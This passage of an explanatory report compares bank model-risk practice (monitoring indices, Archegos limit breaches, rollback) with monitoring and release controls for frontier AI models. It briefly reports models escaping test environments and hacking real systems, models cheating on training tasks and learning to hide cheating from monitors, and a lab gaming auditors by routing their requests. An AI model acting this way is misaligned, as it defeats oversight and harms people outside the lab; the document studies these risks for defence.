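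The number of known victims kept growing. Fortune (2018) reported the bank's first count in August 2018, when the bank set aside $8 million for compensation, and a higher count that November. In 2020 the bank settled with 505 borrowers who had lost their homes, then found 741 more. The CFPB's later total includes other wrong decisions caused by the error, for which the bank was paying about $77.2 million.

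| Date of count | Customers or accounts affected | Foreclosures |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | About 625 | About 400 |
| November 2018 | 870 | About 545 |
| Late 2020 | No new total | 1,246 |
| December 2022 | About 3,200 | No new total |

One of the borrowers, Alicia Hernandez, lost a condominium in New Jersey in 2015. Three years later the bank sent her a letter about the miscalculation and a check for about $15,000.

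The error was hard to see from the results. Borrowers whom the bank wrongly refused a loan modification had missed payments, just like those it rightly refused, so foreclosure was unsurprising in either case. Outcomes analysis could not help much because the bank never saw how these borrowers would have managed with a modified loan.

When the CFPB announced the order, it said the bank had known of the problem for years. According to the order itself, the bank knew about the wrong fees but believed they were harmless. Someone could have tested that belief in 2013 by recalculating the refused applications with the correct fees and counting how many decisions changed. They could have used the same files to check whether the correction worked.

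Even a random check might have been enough. If 1% of refusals were wrong, someone who recalculated 300 randomly chosen refusals by hand, using the program's rules and not the bank's software, would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

In a 2021 order about Wells Fargo's loan-modification tools, the OCC blamed weak controls and too little independent oversight for the bank's failure to detect wrong decisions promptly. Internal audit had also not covered every aspect of the bank's known problems. The OCC required the bank to analyze the risk of error before changing a tool, test afterwards that the change had worked as intended, and evaluate its tools every quarter. It also wanted the bank to look for patterns in customers' complaints.

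The fee calculation was mostly addition, so on its own it would fall outside the 2026 US definition of a model. The larger tool it fed might still count as a model, but a bank that monitored only its most complex models could easily overlook such a formula.

A lab's filters can also cause harm that a review of answers would miss. For example, if a filter wrongly blocks a question about a medicine, the user may leave without an answer. The lab should therefore check samples of both refusals and answers. After fixing a fault, it should rerun on the live system the cases that exposed the fault.

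### Noticing a change in inputs

The right model can still go wrong if the people using it change. Banks often measure this with the population stability index (PSI). Staff divide applicants into groups, usually by credit score, and compare each group's current share with its share when the bank built the model:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

A common rule of thumb is that a result below 0.1 means little has changed, one from 0.1 to 0.25 calls for a closer look, and one above 0.25 is a large shift.

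| Credit score | Old share | New share | Added to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Low | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |

The total is about 0.06, so a bank following the custom would take no action. But suppose 1% of high scorers, 3% of middle scorers and 8% of low scorers default. The expected default rate would then have risen from 3.0% to 3.7%, an increase of almost a quarter, which a lender would want to know.

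Sample size also affects the index. With ten equal groups and 100 applicants in each sample, chance alone would produce a PSI of nearly 0.2 on average. A lab with a million conversations a day has the opposite problem, because almost every shift it measures reflects a real change in usage, even if the cause is as ordinary as the start of the school year.

A lab could use the index to track the mix of subjects, languages or conversation lengths. A large shift would suggest that the last review no longer reflects how people use the model. For example, a version that reviewers tested mainly in English might become popular in Brazil.

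The index is nearly useless for detecting rare dangers. If conversations about making a weapon rise tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1% of the total, the index rises by only about 0.002. Their share would have to grow to about 1.9%, or 190 times its old level, for the index to reach 0.1.

Counting the dangerous category by itself works much better. In a daily sample of 10,000 conversations, the lab would expect one such conversation before the rise and ten after it. An alarm set at five or more would go off by mistake about once every nine months and catch the higher rate on 97% of days.

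This assumes that the lab can recognize these conversations reliably. Suppose an automatic classifier finds all of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. The sample would contain about 51 flagged conversations a day before the rise and 60 after it, a difference that chance could easily produce on a given day. With a sample of one million, the rise would be obvious, from about 5,100 to 5,995. Even then, someone would have to read some of the flagged conversations, because a small increase in the classifier's mistakes could raise the count by the same amount.

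A model can also become less accurate while its inputs stay the same. In a recession, applicants with the same credit scores default more often, even though the PSI stays at zero. An AI model may keep giving last year's tax rates after the law changes.

To notice problems after release, a lab has to measure the quality of the model's answers to real users. It can grade a daily sample and watch for signs that users corrected the model, such as programmers rewriting its code. Banks track how often staff override a model's output for the same reason. These signs won't reveal wrong answers that users believe.

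### How often to check

In its October 2025 slides, the PRA said that banks were not monitoring their AI models often enough. It warned that checks every six months may be too infrequent for models that recalibrate themselves, because these models can quickly exceed the risk a bank has agreed to accept. Most banks varied how often they monitored a model by its risk tier but had no numerical limits in their policies. The PRA suggested clear, measurable triggers for revalidating a model when its performance worsens, and wanted banks to link these triggers to the amount of model risk their boards would accept.

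A frontier model's weights usually stay fixed after release, but much of the system around them changes. A fault put Thai and Chinese characters into some of Claude Sonnet 4's answers for nine days. A single test every six months would have had about a 1 in 20 chance of falling within those days, and could still have missed the fault because it affected only some answers.

Longer gaps between checks let a fault affect more people. Suppose a fault makes a model give dangerous advice to 500 people a week, is equally likely to start at any time, and is certain to be found at the next check. With checks every six months, the fault would last an average of 13 weeks and affect 6,500 people. Daily checks would reduce that to about 36 people.

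Frequent checks bring more false alarms. A daily test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would produce about 18 a year, and staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously. A stricter test produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect small declines.

Factories have long used a running total called a CUSUM (cumulative sum) to deal with this trade-off. Suppose a lab grades 10,000 answers a day and normally finds about 100 failures. Each day it updates the total:

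new total = max(0, old total + today's failures − 105)

In normal use the total stays near zero, because the average day lowers it. If the failure rate rises from 1% to 1.1%, the total grows by about 5 a day, and an alarm set at 50 goes off after about ten days. A rule that reacts only when a single day has more than 130 failures would take five or six weeks on average to detect the same rise. Each rule would give a false alarm roughly once every two years.

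Under the OCC's November 2026 framework, as Morrison Foerster summarise it, banks may set their own monitoring thresholds for each use of AI and watch a system in real time. A lab that did the same might use a schedule like this:

| Check | How often | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Digital fingerprints | Whenever a server starts | Any mismatch |
| Known-answer test on each kind of server | Every hour | Probabilities outside the normal range |
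| Failures in sampled answers | Every day | Running total above 50 |
| Conversations in a dangerous category | Every day | Five or more in 10,000 |
| Mix of subjects and languages | Every week | PSI above 0.1 |

These numbers are illustrative. A lab should set its own from past data and decide in advance who responds to each trigger and what they are allowed to do.

### Three faults that users noticed first

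In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent, and eventually traced them to the faults in its routing, chip settings and compiler.

The three faults overlapped, which made each one harder to find. InfoQ (2025) reports that the fault that produced the stray characters affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2. The compiler fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic runs its models on several makes of chip, and the symptoms differed by platform, so users' reports seemed contradictory.

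Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline, partly, it said, because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still complete the task. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

A fault of this kind may barely change the average failure rate. Suppose a model normally fails on 2% of requests, but 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers and fail 12% of the time. The overall failure rate rises only to 2.08%. But if the lab records which server handled each of a million requests, it will find 960 failures among the 8,000 that went to the wrong servers, instead of the expected 160.

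Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. These are sensible changes, because tests on a separate copy of the model could never have found the routing fault. The compiler fault would have been hard to find even with a known-answer test, since the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Engineers would have had to repeat the test many times on busy servers.

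Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), records the company's discovery on September 12 that one of the faults had also affected an older model, Claude Opus 3. An inventory of the serving software each model used might have revealed this sooner. Anthropic declared the incident over on September 17, about six weeks after the first complaints. The six weeks of complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 suggest that the company still had trouble connecting users' reports with its own changes.

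### Detecting a change from outside

Customers and outside auditors can't see a lab's servers, but they can test whether a model's answers have changed. They need two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the approved version and one from today. Because a model can answer the same prompt in many ways, a few different words prove nothing. The tester has to ask whether the two sets differ from each other more than the answers within each set do:

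gap = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(old, new)

Here S is the average similarity between pairs of answers. Suppose it is 0.62 within the old set, 0.60 within the new set and 0.55 between them, which gives a gap of 0.12. The tester then mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two sets and recalculates the gap, repeating this 1,000 times. If only four of the random gaps are 0.12 or larger, chance is an unlikely explanation for the observed gap.

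Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin used a test of this kind in 2024 to check companies that sell access to Meta's open Llama models. They measured similarity by counting the places where two answers matched. With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically caught an altered model about three-quarters of the time. Eleven of the 31 services they tested gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

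Anyone can run Meta's original weights for comparison, but only the lab can run the original weights of a closed model, so an auditor has to collect answers from the approved version during the review and keep them. If the lab also provides the probability of each token, the auditor can compare those probabilities directly and needs far fewer requests.

A statistical difference between two versions of a model doesn't mean that the newer one is worse. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% between March and June, but their test contained only primes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried composite numbers and found that the March version classified almost every number as prime, while the June version classified almost none as prime. The model's behavior had changed a great deal, but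 neither version was good at the task.

Outside tests also cover only the answers the tester receives. They should detect new weights served to everyone, but could easily miss a fault affecting 0.8% of requests or an experiment on a small group of users. A lab could also recognize an auditor's account and route its requests to the approved version, though ordinary-looking accounts and varied prompts make this harder. The lab's own fingerprints are more precise, but an outsider has to trust the lab to report them honestly, so an auditor should use both fingerprints and outside tests.

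### Watching models inside the lab

A frontier model may be writing code and running programs inside the lab months before its release, so monitoring has to begin earlier than for a bank model, which does little before the bank starts using it. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI wrote that it now monitors every reinforcement-learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested the system OpenAI was using in July 2026 to watch its internal agents and found gaps.

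Training records can help the people who later review the model. If a monitor caught the model cheating on programming tasks halfway through a training run, reviewers know to check the finished version for the same behavior. They should also ask how the lab responded, because training against the monitor may have taught the model to cheat less visibly.

Serious misbehavior is probably rare, so most alarms will be false. Suppose agents complete a million sessions, ten of which contain serious misbehavior. A monitor that catches 90% of serious cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions would raise about 1,009 alarms, of which nine would be real. The lab needs enough people to review every alarm, or a second check that can safely filter them.

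The monitor also needs process verification, because a monitor that has stopped working raises no alarms. The lab can compare the number of sessions its agents ran with the number the monitor read. If the agents ran 50,000 sessions in a day and the monitor read 46,000, someone should find out what happened in the other 4,000.

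## Acting on a bad result: limits, fixes and rollback

A bank can respond to a failing model with anything from a small correction to shutting it off, and a lab has similar options for a frontier model. An alarm protects people only if someone responds to it. One bank lost about $5.5 billion after most of a year in which no one enforced a response to alarms from its risk measures.

### What a bank can do with a failing model

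If a mortgage model starts to fail for one group of borrowers, the bank can restrict it to the others.

The bank can also add an overlay, a correction that staff apply to a model's output without rebuilding the model. If a large local employer closes, a model that relies on last quarter's unemployment rate won't reflect the closure, so staff might add 100 defaults to its forecast of 200. An overlay is quick to apply, but it can hide a fault in the model. If 300 borrowers then default, the corrected forecast matches the outcome even though the model's own forecast was a third too low. The bank should therefore compare both forecasts with the outcome.

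Recalibration changes a model's numbers but keeps its structure. Doubling every prediction would fix the earlier credit model that ranked borrowers correctly but predicted only half their true default rates. Recalibration can't fix a model that ranks borrowers in the wrong order. The bank would have to rebuild that model, which may take months, or withdraw it and let loan officers decide.

In the meantime the bank needs a fallback, ideally one it has already approved. The PRA also wants banks to consider having a kill switch to turn off the failing model "in extremis". A kill switch is of limited use if nobody can do the model's job once the model is off. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's November framework, a bank may test how it would suspend its more consequential AI systems, keep working and recover.

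The Federal Reserve mentions overlays, adjustment and redevelopment in its 2026 guidance but leaves the choice among them to each bank's policy, so a bank can use none of them.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos was the private investment firm of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It used swaps to bet on shares without owning them. Credit Suisse paid Archegos when the shares rose, and Archegos paid the bank when they fell. Archegos put up a deposit, called margin, to protect the bank if it defaulted.

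In 2019 the bank cut the standard margin on these swaps to 7.5%, from an average of about 20%. The margin also stayed fixed in dollars, so if $100 of shares doubled in price, a $7.50 deposit would cover only 3.75% of their value. If the price then fell by a fifth, Archegos would owe $40, and the bank would have only $7.50 to cover it if Archegos couldn't pay.

Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul, Weiss prepared for a committee of the bank's board, describes two limits on this risk. One applied to potential exposure, an estimate of the most the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, leaving out the most extreme 5% of cases. The other applied to the loss in an imagined market crash, after subtracting margin. Archegos broke both repeatedly:

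| Date in 2020 | Measure | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 10 | Potential exposure | $203 million | $20 million |
| July 22 | Severe crash | $828 million | $250 million |
| August 24 | Potential exposure | $528 million | $20 million |
| September 1 | Milder "Bad Week" | Almost $500 million | $250 million |

Staff had some reason to doubt the potential-exposure figures. The bank had changed its method in January 2020, but the new model wasn't ready for equity swaps, so the bank used a simpler fallback for them. Faults in the data and calculations then led staff to distrust the results for every client. A fallback is of little use if staff don't trust it, so it is best to find that out before anyone depends on it.

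The crash scenario also showed Archegos over its limit. It assumed that shares would fall by 30% in developed markets and 45% in emerging ones. At the end of August, the head of the trading business's own risk team asked to use a scenario with falls of 20% and 30% instead. He argued that the shares were easy to sell and that the bank could end the swaps on any day. The independent credit-risk staff agreed, but Archegos was still over its limit under the milder scenario, by a smaller amount.

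The argument was reasonable in theory, but a right to end the swaps reduces risk only if the bank is willing to use it. The business feared losing the client. It also had the right to demand more margin at three days' notice.

In September 2020, a senior committee discussed Archegos but set no deadline for ending the breaches, and it didn't discuss the firm again for almost six months. In October, internal auditors found more than 1,000 open breaches of potential-exposure limits across the bank's trading clients. Market movements had caused 824 of them, and those were 100 days old on average. The auditors blamed the delays partly on the lack of timelines. By early March 2021, the bank's records had flagged Archegos's own breach for 169 days.

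In February 2021 the bank also raised Archegos's potential exposure limit to $50 million, although its guidance allowed at most $10 million for a client with that credit rating, and doubled the crash limit to $500 million. That month its staff drafted new margin rules that would have required about $1.3 billion more from Archegos immediately. Archegos ignored the proposal. On March 8 the committee decided to ask for $250 million if the talks made no progress. Between March 11 and 19, the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion in excess margin, with both risk teams' approval.

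Archegos's largest holdings fell sharply in the week of March 22, and it defaulted on March 26.

This account may be gentle on the board, which commissioned it. It found no evidence that any senior executive on the committee had passed the warnings further up. Archegos had probably also misled the bank about the size of its positions. But the bank's own records show the breaches and the missing deadlines. The measures were high enough, early enough, to justify cutting the risk, even though they didn't predict a $5.5 billion loss. They fell short partly because the portfolio more than doubled after September 2020 and partly because the standard scenarios barely reflected how concentrated it was.

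A warning offers little protection if nobody is required to act on it. After the default, the bank set strict deadlines for fixing breaches, and the board's committee recommended that staff "treat limits as limits".

### The same choices for a frontier model

A lab can respond to a bad result in much the same ways:

| Bank's choice | For a frontier model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict use | Hold the release at 1% of users, or turn off a tool | The fault may also affect the uses that remain |
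| Overlay | Edit the system prompt or tighten a filter | The fault stays in the weights |
| Recalibrate | Train the model a little more | Other behavior may change too |
| Switch to a fallback | Restore an earlier version | Its old faults come back |
| Rebuild | Retrain with a corrected reward | It takes weeks or months |
| Withdraw | Stop serving the version | Customers lose a service they rely on |

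Further training is a poor equivalent of recalibration because it can also change behavior the lab didn't mean to change. A bank that doubles every predicted default rate knows exactly what it has changed, but a lab that trains its model on a few thousand more answers about medicines has to test everything else again.

An edit to the system prompt is the fastest overlay, and OpenAI used one for GPT-4o while it prepared to restore the previous version. But the edit may not reach every user, because companies that build products on a model often write their own system prompts. It can also do harm, as Anthropic's instruction to be less wordy did. The edited version therefore needs its own test, even if a short one.

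A filter's effects are easier to calculate. Suppose an assistant gives a million answers a week about medicines and leaves out a necessary warning in 2% of them. A filter that catches 90% of the bad answers and wrongly blocks 1% of the good ones would stop 18,000 bad answers, let 2,000 through and block 9,800 good ones. That may be acceptable for two weeks, but it's much less attractive as a permanent arrangement, especially if the filter makes the fault less urgent to fix.

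The lab should also keep measuring the model without the filter. If the model's unfiltered error rate rose from 2% to 4%, the number of bad answers reaching users would rise only from 2,000 to 4,000, and the lab might not notice how much worse the model had become.

### Approval with conditions

If a reviewer finds a version good enough for only some uses, or runs out of time, a lab could release it with limits, as the 2026 guidance allows for banks. For example, the lab could release the version for text only while reviewers finish testing its voice mode.

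Conditions on an approval are easy to forget, as JPMorgan's unfinished spreadsheet repairs showed. A lab can avoid this by making approvals expire and having its servers enforce the terms. If reviewers have approved a version for text only, until June 1, the servers can refuse voice requests from the start. On June 1 they can return users to the last fully reviewed version unless someone has renewed the approval.

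Automatic expiry will occasionally remove a good version because a reviewer was late. That's annoying, but it gives the people who want the version a reason to make sure the review gets done, whereas at Credit Suisse delay favored the people who wanted to keep trading.

### Why a rollback may not undo the harm

To restore an earlier version, the lab needs enough servers to run it, and that version must still work with the current software. Even then, several problems can prevent a clean rollback.

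A lab can't recall a model's weights once they have been published or stolen. It can offer a corrected version and ask people to switch, but anyone with a copy can keep running the old one or train it further. A lab that plans to publish weights should therefore serve the model from its own computers for a few weeks first, when it can still withdraw the model.

Customers also come to depend on a new version's behavior. Suppose a pharmacy's software looks for the warning in the last line of each answer because the new version puts it there. If the lab restores a version that puts warnings at the top, the software may drop them, and the rollback would then cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Labs can reduce this risk by letting customers test against the fallback version before releasing the new one.

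People also get used to a version. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days. A lab might face similar complaints if it withdrew a version for a safety fault that most users had never noticed.

A rollback doesn't reverse what a model has already done. JPMorgan still had to close its trades after it restored the old VaR model. Similarly, if an agent has sent payments or deleted files, the lab needs a record of the agent's actions to repair the damage.

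Some of this harm can happen before release, as it did in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Johnson (2026) writes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies also escaped internal test environments in the summer of 2026, and that some hacked real systems. Gangwar (2026) writes in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that one target was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

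A faulty model used inside a lab can also introduce faults into its successor through code or training data it has written. Removing the model leaves that work in place. The lab should label everything an unreviewed version produces so that staff can find it later.

### Anthropic's pauses in November 2026

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced several steps that apply before a model reaches the public.

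Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better protect its weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. It had separately limited one model's use inside the company while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring.

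As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei suggested that a law should initially set this wait at 60 to 90 days.

The training delay probably does little to slow AI progress, because it applies to one training run while other research continues. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

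The group expects a larger effect from the 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it in place while AI takes over more of the research. The wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months. All these estimates are very uncertain.

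Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly behind the new one. These results don't independently confirm the group's estimates, since both come from the AI Futures Project's model.

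The training delay was meant to do more than slow progress. Six weeks of security work could be valuable even if the delay barely postpones dangerous capabilities. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

It's harder to tell what would end the delay. Amodei said Anthropic could extend it "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January, but he gave no standard that outsiders can check. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the pause simply fell in a natural gap between training runs. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic may be able to answer that.

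The 14-day wait has a similar gap. As Amodei words it, the wait ends after 14 days regardless of what the tests have found. Anthropic could strengthen it by listing which tests must be complete by day 14 and which results would extend the wait. This might help more than adding a few days.

### A decision rule for one update

Suppose the invented lab is ready to release build 12 of its assistant, which gives shorter answers. The main worry is that it may leave out warnings about medicines. The lab tolerates a missing warning in up to 0.1% of the answers that need one. The last fully reviewed version is build 9.

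Users ask ten million such questions a week. With 1% of users on build 12, the lab can grade 10,000 of its answers in less than a day. Before the launch, it agrees on this rule, using the traffic-light boundaries worked out earlier for 10,000 trials:

| Missing warnings in 10,000 answers | What happens | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 14 | The release grows to 10% of users | Release manager | Next working day |
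| 15 to 23 | The release stays at 1%, and the developers must explain the result | Head of validation or a named deputy | 48 hours, then build 9 returns automatically |
| 24 or more | Build 9 returns | Engineer on duty, without asking anyone | One hour |

The middle row matters most because a version that leaves out warnings twice as often as the lab allows would fall in it about two times in three. An instruction to "look into it" would therefore be dangerously vague. A version exactly at the limit would occasionally fall in that row too, but would usually be delayed by only two days.

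Suppose the first sample contains 18 missing warnings. The developers say that the grader is too strict, but pharmacists read the 18 answers and confirm that the warnings are missing. A second sample contains 21 more, for a total of 39 in 20,000 answers. A version at the limit would average 20 and would reach 39 or more by chance only about once in 9,000 times, so the head of validation restores build 9.

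Build 12 has been live for at most three days. At a failure rate of about 0.2%, roughly 86 answers would have lacked a warning in that time, compared with 8,600 if every user had received the build.

The developers could have proposed an overlay instead, such as a line about warnings in the system prompt. The rule allows this if the model with the overlay passes the same test within the 48 hours. The overlay then expires after 14 days, and by then the developers must have retrained the model or gone back to build 9.

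Nobody may change the grader, the boundaries or the set of questions while a decision is open. The head of validation can extend the deadline once, by 48 hours, and must give the board a written reason. Otherwise, the servers restore build 9 automatically.

The lab should also rehearse the switch before launch by moving a small share of users to build 9 and back. It needs to know whether the switch takes an hour or a day before it relies on the bottom row.
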